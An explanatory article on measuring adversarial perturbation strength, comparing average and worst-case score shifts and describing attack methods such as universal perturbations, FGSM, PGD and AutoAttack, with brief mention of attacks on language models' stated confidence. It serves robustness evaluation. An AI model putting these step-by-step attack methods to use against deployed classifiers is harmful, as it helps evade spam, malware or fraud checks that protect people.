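# Average and worst-case score shift as measures of adversarial perturbation strength

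## What is a prediction score, and what counts as shifting it?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input, chosen to move the output in a direction someone wants. At a conference on spam in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that a program could learn which words to add to a junk email to get it past a spam filter. Since about 2013, much of the research has dealt with neural networks that classify images, where a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a confident correct answer into a confident wrong one.

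An evaluator can measure a perturbation's strength by the average change in the model's output over many inputs, or by the largest change that any search has found. Both measures require a numerical output, and models produce several kinds.

### Kinds of score

A trained model is a function that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph or the words of an essay, and returns one or more numbers. The prediction score is the one the evaluator chooses to track.

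A classifier that chooses among K classes first computes K raw scores, z₁ to z_K, which practitioners call logits. A logit can be any real number, and the class with the largest logit becomes the predicted label. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Logits of 3, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The probability of the predicted class is the model's confidence. It matches the chance that the answer is correct only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers with 84 per cent confidence are right 84 per cent of the time.

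The margin is the gap between the scores of two classes, usually the logit of the correct class minus the largest logit among the others. In the example, it is 3 − 1 = 2 if the first class is correct. The margin is positive when the predicted label is correct and negative when it is wrong, so it tracks the decision more directly than any single logit does. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses the margin with its sign reversed as one of the objectives an attack can maximise.

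Other models have no classes. A regression model returns a continuous quantity, such as a price or a quality rating for a photograph. A language model that marks essays returns a grade, often a whole number from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. Whole-number grades are coarse, so a growing perturbation may leave the grade unchanged for a long while and then lower it by a full point. Neither output has a label to flip unless somebody adds a cut-off, such as a pass mark.

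### What the attacker may do

A threat model defines which perturbations an attacker may use and what the attacker knows. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that without a threat model, a claim that a model is robust is either impossible or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no limits could replace the picture.

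An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one. In malware detection, usually only one direction matters, because an attacker gains from making a malicious program look harmless but not from the reverse.

For images, the standard way to limit the attacker's capabilities is a perturbation budget, written ε. The attacker may submit any image x′ whose distance from the original x is at most ε. Three distances are common:

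- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value in the image.
- ℓ2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change a few values a lot or many values a little.
- ℓ0 is the number of values changed, whatever the size of each change.

Image files usually store each colour channel of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to scale these values to between 0 and 1. A budget of ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞ allows the attacker to raise or lower every channel of every pixel by up to 8 on the original scale, about 3 per cent of the full range. Some papers write the same budget as 0.031 and others as 8.

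An ε can only be interpreted together with the distance it limits. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255, the most an ℓ∞ budget of that size allows, moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. That is well outside an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which is common for images of this size. But the ℓ2 budget allows a single value to change by 127/255, which the ℓ∞ budget does not, so neither set of allowed images contains the other.

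Budgets of this kind are convenient, but Carlini and colleagues call them a highly limited representation of real threats. They defend using them because a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. Where distance makes little sense, the threat model describes the permitted changes in another way. For example, it may allow a malware author to rewrite a program as much as they like, provided it still causes harm.

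NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries and read the replies. Gray-box attacks fall in between. The white-box assumption is very strong, and evaluators make it mainly to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. Some services return a confidence score, which lets an attacker see whether each attempt raises or lowers it, but if a service returns only a label, the score can shift a long way before the attacker sees any change.

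### Success rate and robust accuracy

Most published results are based on the model's predicted labels. The attack success rate is the share of inputs, or of attempts, on which an attack reaches its stated goal. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

Robust accuracy and attack success rate do not always add up to 100 per cent, because papers use different denominators. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack then makes it misclassify 450 of those. Robust accuracy is 45 per cent. The success rate is 50 per cent of the images the model first classified correctly, or 45 per cent of all images. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers also count any image whose label the attack changes, even if the original label was wrong. If the attack changes the label on 80 of the 100 images the model first misclassified,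 the success rate by that rule is 53 per cent of all images.

Differences in the threat model distort a comparison more than differences in the denominator. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against directly comparing success rates across threat models or attackers' objectives. A high success rate for planting a hidden trigger during training measures a different risk from a high success rate for sticking a printed patch on an object.

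### A shift is not a changed label

The score shift is the score after the perturbation minus the score before it, counted as positive in the direction the attacker wants. If s(x) is the score, δ the perturbation and d equals +1 for an attacker who wants a higher score and −1 for one who wants a lower score, then

shift = d × [s(x + δ) − s(x)]

A negative value means that the perturbation moved the score in the opposite direction from the one intended. Keeping the sign matters because random noise pushes scores both ways, so averaging absolute values would overstate the noise's strength.

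If an attack on a two-class model lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.95 to 0.55, the score shifts by 0.40 but the label stays the same. A
fall from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the label with a shift of only 0.02. An attack success rate counts only the second case, although the first shift is twenty times as large. Which matters more depends on how the output is used. A system that acts on the label alone is affected only by the second shift, while a clinic that sends every scan below 0.80 confidence to a radiologist is affected only by the first.

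An attack can easily shift a classifier's confidence by a large amount without changing the predicted label. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) tests such attacks on a ResNet, a standard image network, trained to sort CIFAR-100 images into 100 classes. The attacks discard any step that would change the label. The model's mean confidence was 0.916 before the attacks. An attack designed to make it underconfident lowered the mean to 0.465, using about 74 queries per image and no access to the model's internals, and one designed to make it overconfident raised the mean to 0.996. Accuracy stayed at 0.881 throughout, and the usual count of changed labels would be zero for both attacks.

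Something similar holds for language models that state their confidence in words. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), attacks that had to keep the answer the same shifted the stated confidence about as much, on average, as attacks that could change the answer.

As late as 2018, the review *Adversarial Examples* noted that the literature had not explored attacks on confidence. A year later, Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019) argued in *FDA* that the fooling rate, the share of labels changed, hides most of what happens to the scores, even among successful attacks. For example, the fooling rate counts an attack as fully successful when it changes a hound to a terrier, which is a similar class. It does the same when the new label is absurd but the original class may still have a comparatively high probability, just below that of the new label.

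They proposed two further measures, which rank the classes from most to least confident. Old Label New Rank is the original label's rank after the attack, and New Label Old Rank is the rank the new top label held before it. For both, a larger number is worse for the model. On VGG-16, an image classifier with a thousand classes, an established attack that works on the margin had a fooling rate of 99.90 per cent, meaning it changed the label of that share of images. But the old label dropped only to rank 29 on average, and the new label had been at about rank 6. Their own Feature Disruptive Attack, which disrupts the network's internal layers instead of targeting its final scores, had a slightly lower fooling rate of 97.80 per cent, but it sent the old label down to rank 455 and brought the new one up from rank 433.

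The objection is sound, but ranks are an imperfect fix because they record the order of the probabilities and not their size. With a thousand classes, the probabilities at ranks 29 and 455 may both be so close to zero that the difference has no practical effect, while an old label at rank 2 might still have a probability of 0.49 or of 0.001. Ganeshan and colleagues also averaged the ranks over misclassified images only, so their measure also misses large drops in confidence that don't change the label. The signed shift avoids both problems but has a different one.

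### The size of a shift depends on the scale

The same shift in a logit can produce very different shifts in probability. Suppose a perturbation to a two-class model raises the first class's logit by 2 and leaves the second's at 0. If the first logit starts at 0, that class's probability goes from 0.50 to 0.88. If it starts at 5, the probability goes from 0.9933 to 0.9991. The first probability shift is about 66 times the second, because softmax flattens out near probabilities of 0 and 1. The odds, meaning the first class's probability divided by the second's, grow by a factor of about 7.4 in both cases.

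This flattening probably explains part of a pattern in Obadinma and colleagues' experiments. They started from CIFAR-100 images on which the ResNet was about 90 per cent confident and tried to shift that confidence by ten percentage points in each direction. Lowering it took 8.5 queries on average, and raising it took 36.5. The two tasks look similar in probability, but in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) the step down from 0.90 to the 0.78 that the attack actually reached is about 0.9, while the step up to 0.99 is about 2.4.

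Logits avoid the flattening but have troubles of their own. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves every probability as it was, so a perturbation that raised all of them by 2 would produce a logit shift of 2 and have no effect on anything. The margin removes this problem, since the constant cancels. What the margin cannot remove is the choice of units. As Croce and Hein point out, multiplying all of a classifier's logits by a positive constant gives a second classifier that makes the same decision on every input, with different probabilities. Suppose model B is model A with its logits multiplied by ten, and one perturbation moves both across the boundary between two classes:

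| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before and after | 0.4 → −0.1 | 4 → −1 |
| Shift in margin | 0.5 | 5 |
| Probability before and after | 0.60 → 0.48 | 0.98 → 0.27 |
| Shift in probability | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Label changed | yes | yes |

Model B looks ten times as fragile when measured by margin and almost six times as fragile when measured by probability, but both models predict the same class for every input.

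The units can also interfere with the attack itself. Croce and Hein attacked a published CIFAR-10 model whose probabilities were so close to 1 that the gradient, which an attacker uses to decide how to change each pixel, rounded to zero almost everywhere, so a standard attack achieved little. When they divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's decisions, the same attack gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

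We therefore learn little from knowing only that one model's score moved further than another's. Two models are comparable when they share a scale and a threat model, and for probabilities it helps to give the starting score as well, since a model at 0.99 has almost no room to rise. Where logits come in different units, a ratio can cancel them. Croce and Hein divide the margin by the gap between the first and third largest logits, so the result stays the same if every logit is shifted by the same constant or multiplied by the same positive constant. Grades also need to be adjusted for scale, since two extra points on an essay is half the length of a scale from 1 to 5 but less than a quarter of a scale from 1 to 10.

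## What do the average shift and the worst-case shift each tell us?

A score shift measures the effect of one perturbation on one input. An evaluator usually runs several perturbations on hundreds or thousands of inputs, then summarizes the resulting shifts in one or two numbers. The evaluator can take an average or a maximum over the inputs, the perturbations or both, so the average shifts in two papers can measure different things.

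### The formulas

Let sᵢⱼ be the shift that perturbation j causes on input i, for n inputs and m perturbations. The average shift of perturbation j is its mean over the inputs:

average shift of j = (s₁ⱼ + s₂ⱼ + … + sₙⱼ) / n

To average over the perturbations as well, an evaluator adds up all n × m shifts and divides by n × m. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025), which studies scores for how strongly a model has memorised a piece of data, compares attacks by an average shift it calls "expected attack advantage", the expected difference between the scores of attacked and untouched data.

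The largest shift found is the largest entry in the table:

largest shift found = max over i and j of sᵢⱼ

A maximum over the perturbations alone gives the per-input worst case, one number for each input. The true worst-case shift on an input xᵢ is a maximum over every perturbation the budget ε allows, whether or not anyone has tried it. With s for the score and d for the attacker's direction, as before:

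true worst case for xᵢ = max over all δ of size at most ε of d × [s(xᵢ + δ) − s(xᵢ)]

Nobody can try every allowed change to a photograph, so the largest shift found may be smaller than the true worst-case shift. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) points out that current collections of attacks leave the size of this gap unknown. Researchers still use the term "worst-case robustness" when they have only run attacks. *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020) explains that they do so because an attacker with full access to a network optimises the perturbation to confuse that network as much as possible. The term describes the attacker's aim and doesn't guarantee that the search found the largest possible shift.

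### Three perturbations on four inputs

Suppose an evaluator tries perturbations A, B and C on four inputs and records how much each one raises the probability of a wrong class.

| Perturbation | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.105 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.0125 |
| Per-input worst case | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.2525 |

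There are four natural ways to reduce this table to one number:

- The mean of everything is the sum of the twelve shifts, 1.03, divided by 12, or 0.086.
- The best single perturbation's mean is 0.14, which belongs to B. "Best" here means best for the attacker.
- The mean of the per-input worst cases is (0.20 + 0.12 + 0.60 + 0.09) / 4 = 0.2525.
- The overall maximum is 0.60, from B on input 3.

The largest of these is about seven times the smallest, although all four come from the same twelve measurements. They also come out in the same order for any table:

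mean of everything ≤ best single perturbation's mean ≤ mean of per-input worst cases ≤ overall maximum

The overall mean is the average of the perturbations' own means (0.105, 0.14 and 0.0125), so it can't exceed the largest of them, 0.14. The perturbation with that mean shifts each input's score by at most the input's worst case, which is the largest shift any of the perturbations causes on that input. Averaging over the inputs preserves this inequality, so 0.14 can't exceed the mean of the per-input worst cases, 0.2525. That mean can't exceed the overall maximum, because the overall maximum is the largest of the per-input worst cases.

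The best single perturbation's mean shift equals the mean of the per-input worst cases only if that perturbation is the strongest on every input. In the example, A is strongest on inputs 2 and 4, B on input 3 and C on input 1, so an attacker who can switch between them gains an average of 0.1125 per input over one who always uses B. Dropping C would lower the mean of the per-input worst cases to 0.2275, even though C's own mean is close to zero.

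The order holds only if all four numbers come from the same inputs, perturbations and weights. It can fail across experiments, because a reusable perturbation optimized for a week may well produce a larger shift than a per-input attack stopped after a few steps.

In *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026) study decisions such as which treatment to give a patient when a variable like a cholesterol reading may be off by up to ε. For 5,000 perturbed samples, they plot two of these summaries side by side: the mean outcome over all perturbations and the mean of each test case's worst outcome.

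### Which attacker each summary describes

The mean of everything fits a case in which nobody chooses the perturbation. It also depends on which perturbations the evaluator listed. If the evaluator adds a fourth perturbation that does nothing to the four inputs, the mean of everything falls from 0.086 to 0.064 even though the model is no safer, while the other three summaries stay the same. By contrast, Harikumar and colleagues prove that a larger budget can never make the true worst case better, because the larger set still contains every perturbation in the smaller one.

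The choice between the average and the worst case can matter a good deal. *Auto-ART* (2026) compares the robustness of ten image classifiers under ℓ∞ attacks alone with their robustness under several distances. Robustness falls by 12.3 percentage points when averaged over the distances, and by 23.5 points when measured at the worst distance for each model.

The mean shift under the best single perturbation measures what an attacker can do when they must choose one change before seeing the inputs, such as a sticker on a camera lens. The mean of the per-input worst cases measures what an attacker can do when they see each input and can compute a new change for it. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) explains that a per-input perturbation requires knowledge of the exact input, while a single general one does not.

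The overall maximum measures how far an attacker can shift the score by choosing both the input and the perturbation. For example, someone who needs only one forged invoice to pass an automatic check can try every perturbation on many invoices and submit the one that works best.

### Universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is one fixed change that the attacker adds to every input. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that such changes exist for image classifiers and can be almost invisible. The paper defines a universal perturbation as a change v that stays within a budget and, for an image x drawn at random, has at least a 1 − δ chance of making the model label x + v differently from x, where δ is the share of images on which the attacker is willing to fail.

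Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images. Whenever v does not yet change an image's label, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that would, adds it to v and brings the total back within the budget. It repeats this pass until v changes the label on a large enough share of the images.

On CaffeNet, an early image classifier, a single pattern with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, about 4 per cent of a typical image's norm, changed the label on 85 per cent of the validation images. Random patterns of the same size changed the label on only 10 per cent. With an ℓ∞ limit of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, patterns computed for six networks changed the labels on 77.8 to 93.7 per cent of images not used to compute them. Some patterns also worked on other networks. One computed for VGG-19 changed more than half the labels on each of the other five.

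Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explained the gap between 85 and 10 per cent by looking at the direction in which each image most easily crosses into another class. They found that these directions cluster in a small part of the space, so a pattern computed for other images can do better than noise. If the directions were unrelated, a universal perturbation would have to be about as large as a random one that works, which for most images means a size of around 20,000, ten times what they used. A random pattern confined to the 100 main directions changed 38 per cent of the labels, without any further search.

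The original paper counts changed labels, but the same idea applies to scores. Shumitskaya (2022), in *Universal Perturbation Attack on Differentiable No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, trained universal perturbations that raise the scores given by seven image- and video-quality models.

Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, make the difference between the two kinds of attacker explicit. A decoder reconstructs a transmitted message from a noisy signal. Their universal attack looks for the one perturbation with the highest mean loss over all signals, where the loss measures how wrong the decoder's output is. The per-input attack maximises the loss on each signal separately, and the evaluator averages afterwards. So the universal attacker gets the maximum of a mean, and the per-input attacker gets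 the mean of the maxima. For a neural decoder called CrossMPT, with one particular code and little background noise, they measured these error rates, with every perturbation limited to a thousandth of the signal's ℓ2 size:

| Perturbation | Messages decoded wrongly |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 50,000 |
| Random | 1 in 9,800 |
| Universal | 1 in 640 |
| Per-input | 1 in 26 |

These are error rates rather than score shifts, but the proof of the ordering works for any numbers in the cells, including 0 for a correct message and 1 for a wrong one. The universal perturbation causes about 15 times as many errors as random noise, and the per-input attack causes about 25 times as many as the universal perturbation. An overall maximum would add nothing here, because it is 1 if the decoder gets even one message wrong.

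### Does the average measure consistency?

A perturbation can have a high average shift without working reliably. In the example, B's mean shift is 0.14, a third higher than A's 0.105, but only because of input 3. On the other three inputs, B's mean shift is −0.013, which is slightly worse for the attacker than leaving the inputs unchanged. A raises the score by about 0.1 on every input.

C fails in a different way. It moves the score by 0.20 on two of the four inputs, but in opposite directions, and the two shifts cancel. Three more statistics separate the cases:

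| Perturbation | Mean shift | Standard deviation | Inputs moved by more than 0.05 | Mean absolute shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.105 | 0.013 | 4 of 4 | 0.105 |
| B | 0.14 | 0.31 | 1 of 4 | 0.165 |
| C | 0.0125 | 0.17 | 1 of 4 | 0.1125 |

The fourth column counts only shifts in the attacker's direction that exceed a threshold. Without the threshold, it would also count B's shift of 0.01 on input 2. The mean absolute shift shows that C has a real effect on the model, which its signed mean doesn't show. But it can't replace the signed mean, because it makes C look slightly stronger than A.

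The evaluator can also use the standard deviation to judge how far to trust the mean. Dividing it by the square root of the number of inputs gives the standard error, which is roughly how much the mean would vary from one sample of four inputs to another. For B the standard error is about 0.15, which is larger than the mean, so four inputs are too few to tell whether B works at all.

The average shift measures the total effect, since multiplying it by the number of inputs gives the sum of all the shifts. For someone who profits from the sum of many scores, a shift of 0.60 on one input is worth as much as a shift of 0.15 on each of four. B is the better attack for that person if its mean shift stays as high on new inputs.

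Some papers already report more than the average shift. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) plants misleading text in audio-visual material and measures how far the score of the attacker's chosen answer rises relative to the other wrong answers. It reports both the mean shift and the number of questions on which the shift is positive. Late in the network, the shift was positive on 27 of the 28 questions that the base model answered correctly both with and without the attack, so the attack had a consistent effect even on questions where the answer didn't change.

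*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) reports the mean, median, 95th percentile and interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values). It calculates each input's "attackability" as 1 divided by the size of the smallest change that flips the prediction, after adding 0.00000001 to that size to avoid division by zero. An input exactly on the boundary between two classes would score 100 million and dominate the mean of any ordinary dataset, so the other statistics matter more for this measure than for most.

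### Consistent attacks and consistent predictions

The word "consistency" is also confusing, because researchers apply it both to attacks and to models. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) applies it to attacks, describing universal perturbations as able to "consistently mislead a model across multiple inputs". *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) uses the word differently, calling an attack consistent if it changes the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same.

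*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) introduces the Decision Consistency Framework, which measures how consistent a model's predictions are under six mild changes to an image: a rotation of two degrees, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. Label stability is the share of the six changes that leave the predicted label unchanged. Confidence deviation is the mean absolute change in the model's top probability. The consistency score is the average of label stability and 1 minus the confidence deviation. If five of the six changes keep the label and the confidence moves by 0.06 on average, the score is (0.833 + 0.94) / 2 = 0.89.

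In the table of A, B and C, an attack is more consistent when the shifts along its row are more similar. Kalita and Singh's score instead measures consistency down a column, across several perturbations of one input. None of their six changes is meant to fool the model, so a high score shows that harmless edits leave a prediction unchanged, but not what a deliberate attack could do.

A consistent prediction can also be wrong. On a set of retinal scans, one network was right 63 per cent of the time but kept its label under 91 per cent of the mild changes. In another test, Kalita and Singh trained the last layer of a ten-class model for only 50 steps. Its mean confidence was only 0.255, but its consistency score was 0.945, because a probability that starts so low has little room to fall. The confidence deviation can also miss a change of label. If an edit changes the prediction from cat at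 0.80 to dog at 0.80, the deviation is zero.

The consistency score gave mixed results against attacks. Kalita and Singh tested how well it separates attacked images from clean ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For an ordinary attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, the consistency score reached 0.83 and plain confidence only 0.37, since the attack makes the model very sure of the wrong class. They then used an attack that also tries to keep the new prediction stable under the six edits. With a budget of 4/255 and a heavy weight on stability, the consistency score's result fell to 0.09, meaning the attacked images looked more stable than the clean ones. However, only 6 per cent of attempts changed the label, compared with 98 per cent without the stability requirement. Kalita and Singh did not test stronger attacks of this kind, which might do better.

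### One input can decide the maximum

In the example, input 3 alone determines the overall maximum. If the evaluator removes that input, the maximum drops from 0.60 to 0.20. Removing any other input leaves it at 0.60.

With only four inputs, removing one can also change the mean substantially, as it did for B, but the possible change shrinks as the sample grows. When the score is a probability, every shift lies between −1 and 1, so removing one of n inputs can change a perturbation's mean by at most 2 / (n − 1), or about 0.002 for 1,000 inputs. The maximum can still fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0, however many inputs remain.

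Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, make this criticism using an input's radius of robustness, which is how large a change it can withstand before the label becomes wrong, rather than how far the score moves under a fixed budget. Worst-case robustness is the smallest radius in the dataset, and removing the input that has it would probably change the result. They also object to the mean radius because, for the same classifier, it is low on a dataset with many inputs near the boundary between classes and high on one with many easy inputs.

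Their remedy is to divide each radius by a measure of how easy the input is. For a two-class logistic regression, which draws a straight boundary, that measure is the logit margin. The radius divided by the margin is the same for every correctly classified input, so the result doesn't depend on which of these inputs the evaluator drew. This relation is only approximate for deep networks. The correction can also hide risk that a user may care about. If half of a hospital's scans are borderline cases, its actual risk is high, but a score adjusted for difficulty would not show it.

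The maximum of 0.60 is a poor estimate of the model's general robustness, because another sample of inputs could have given 0.20. It is still an accurate record of how far B moved input 3. An evaluator who reports a maximum should therefore say which input produced it and check that the input is not corrupt or mislabelled.

### Which decision calls for which metric

The average is the natural starting point for accidental noise, because nobody chooses the perturbation. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) objects that worst-case research ignores whether real processes would ever produce the inputs it finds. It instead proposes a guarantee that limits the probability that a model's outputs differ too much on two randomly drawn similar inputs. Similarly, *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) estimates an upper limit on a network's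 mean squared error under random noise. The limit should hold with high probability, and estimating it requires no access to the network's internals.

An average suits accidental noise only if its weights match how often each disturbance occurs and users experience the whole mixture. Someone with a broken sensor, for example, experiences one fault all day. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) uses the worst fault scenario as its main measure of relative robustness because a mean can hide failures concentrated in a few scenarios. The choice of measure affects how useful a defence appears. On one air-quality dataset, a defence based on adversarial attacks reduced the benchmark's measure of added error by 0.136 in the worst scenario but by only 0.034 on average.

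For one reusable attack, the evaluator should report the best single perturbation's mean shift and the share of inputs it moves, both measured on inputs that weren't used to choose the perturbation. B came out ahead in the example because of a single input, and it would probably do worse on the next four. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made this check, they found only a small loss. For GoogLeNet, the success rate under the ℓ∞ budget was 80.8 per cent on the images used to compute the pattern and 78.9 per cent on new ones.

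The per-input worst case is the right measure when a determined attacker can tailor the change to each input. It should be averaged over the inputs if every failure does separate damage, as with spam that gets through a filter. If the attacker needs only one failure, as with the forged invoice, the maximum over all inputs is the better figure. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) makes a similar case for software agents, which it tests against many trained adversaries. Attack settings that defeat one defence often fail against another, so a mean over settings mixes strong attacks with weak ones, and an agent that does well on average may still fail catastrophically against one of them. The paper also warns that judging agents only by their worst result can be too conservative when less is at stake, and in such cases it averages over the most damaging few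 per cent of attackers.

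## How is the strongest attack found, and how far can it fall short of the true worst case?

The true worst-case shift comes from the perturbation that moves the score furthest while staying within the budget ε and leaving a valid image. Nobody can find this perturbation exactly for most neural networks, but a short formula gives it for a linear score, and the standard attacks on networks developed from that formula.

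### The exact answer for a linear score

Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker may move each value by up to ε independently of the others. To raise the score, they add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. Each value then contributes ε times the absolute size of its weight, so

largest shift = ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

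With weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and a budget of 0.1, the largest shift is 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35. No allowed change does better, because each value already contributes as much as it can. The true figure can be slightly smaller, but only because a pixel already at its maximum can't go higher.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this calculation to explain why models with many inputs are so easy to fool. The shift grows with every pixel added, even though the budget stays the same. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has a size of 0.001 and ε is 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record, the score can move by 0.59.

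Random noise of the same size does almost nothing. If a coin flip decides whether each value goes up or down by ε, most of the contributions cancel. The average shift is zero, and the typical shift (one standard deviation) is

ε × √(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

When all the weights have the same size, the worst shift is proportional to n and the typical random shift to √n, so their ratio is √150,528, or about 388. In the example, random noise would typically move the score by 0.0015, compared with 0.59 in the worst case. Unequal weights lower the ratio, to about 310 if they follow a bell curve and to 1 if a single pixel has all the weight.

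An evaluator who adds random noise to an image and sees the score barely move has learned very little about the worst case. Repeating the test with new noise raises the largest shift found, but slowly. With equal weights, the largest shift from a million random patterns would typically be about five standard deviations, which is 1.3 per cent of the worst-case shift. The chance that a given pattern reaches even a tenth of the worst-case shift is below 1 in 10³²⁶.

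Training on random noise is a poor substitute for training on attacks. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on attacked images of handwritten digits, its error rate under attack fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. When they trained with random noise of the same maximum size instead, the error rate was 86.2 or 90.4 per cent, depending on the kind of noise.

### Following the gradient

A neural network isn't linear, but very close to a given input it behaves almost as if it were, and its gradient there plays the part of the weights. The gradient is a list with one number per pixel value, which measures how quickly the output changes as that value changes. Goodfellow and colleagues put it into the linear formula and obtained the fast gradient sign method:

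δ = ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

The loss is the number that training minimises, and it is large when the model is wrong. The attack needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

For logistic regression the method is exact, because the loss rises steadily as the weighted sum moves the wrong way. An attack with a budget of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised one such model's error in telling 3s from 7s from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent.

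For deep networks, a single full-size gradient step only approximates the strongest attack, and the approximation is worse than the linear explanation suggests. Many networks compute a function made of flat pieces joined at edges. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its attacked version lie on different pieces, and that the network is markedly less linear along the attack's direction than along a random one. The gradient at the original image may therefore no longer apply where the step ends.

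The usual remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this method, projected gradient descent or PGD, the standard attack:

1. Start at the original image or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
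4. Return any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the nearest allowed value, and do the same for values outside the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

With ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, a pixel value that starts at 0.50 reaches 0.53 after three steps and stays there if the gradient stays positive. If the gradient turns negative because other pixels have changed, the value comes back down, which the one-step method can't do.

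PGD climbs to a local maximum, a point that no small step improves, but a higher one may exist elsewhere. Random restarts run the attack from several starting points and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of a handful of images. The runs ended at points that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They conceded that isolated maxima with much larger losses might exist, since their experiments showed only that gradient methods rarely reach them.

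Restarts still help in practice. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that most attacks benefit from them, especially against models trained for robustness. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random starts per image raised the attack success rate on all four datasets but did not change which type of model was more fragile.

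### Which loss to maximise

Attacks usually maximise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. This minimises that probability, so cross-entropy is the right objective if the probability is the score of interest. It can be the wrong one if the evaluator wants to know whether the label changes. Suppose one perturbation of a ten-class model lowers the correct class to 0.12 and leaves the other nine at about 0.098 each, while another lowers it to 0.45 and raises one rival to 0.55. Cross-entropy is higher for the first perturbation, but only the second changes the label.

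Cross-entropy also gives almost no gradient when the model is very confident, which is why the overconfident CIFAR-10 model described earlier resisted a standard attack. The margin with its sign reversed avoids both problems, though extreme logits can still cause numerical errors. The ratio that Croce and Hein built from the margin is also unaffected by rescaling. They ran the same attack with each loss on 43 models. The average robust accuracy was 54.0 per cent with cross-entropy, 49.5 with the margin and 48.5 with the ratio. The last two are close on average, but on individual models the attack was up to 21 points weaker with the margin than with the ratio, and never more than 5 points stronger.

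### AutoAttack

PGD still requires someone to choose a step size, and a bad choice makes a model look robust. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD sets the step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to explore the whole allowed region, and checks its progress at set points. In a run of 100 steps, the first checks come after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or the best result has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of the 43 models.

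They then combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which has no settings for the user to tune:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with the ratio loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, aimed at the same nine classes.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes in up to 5,000 queries and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients.

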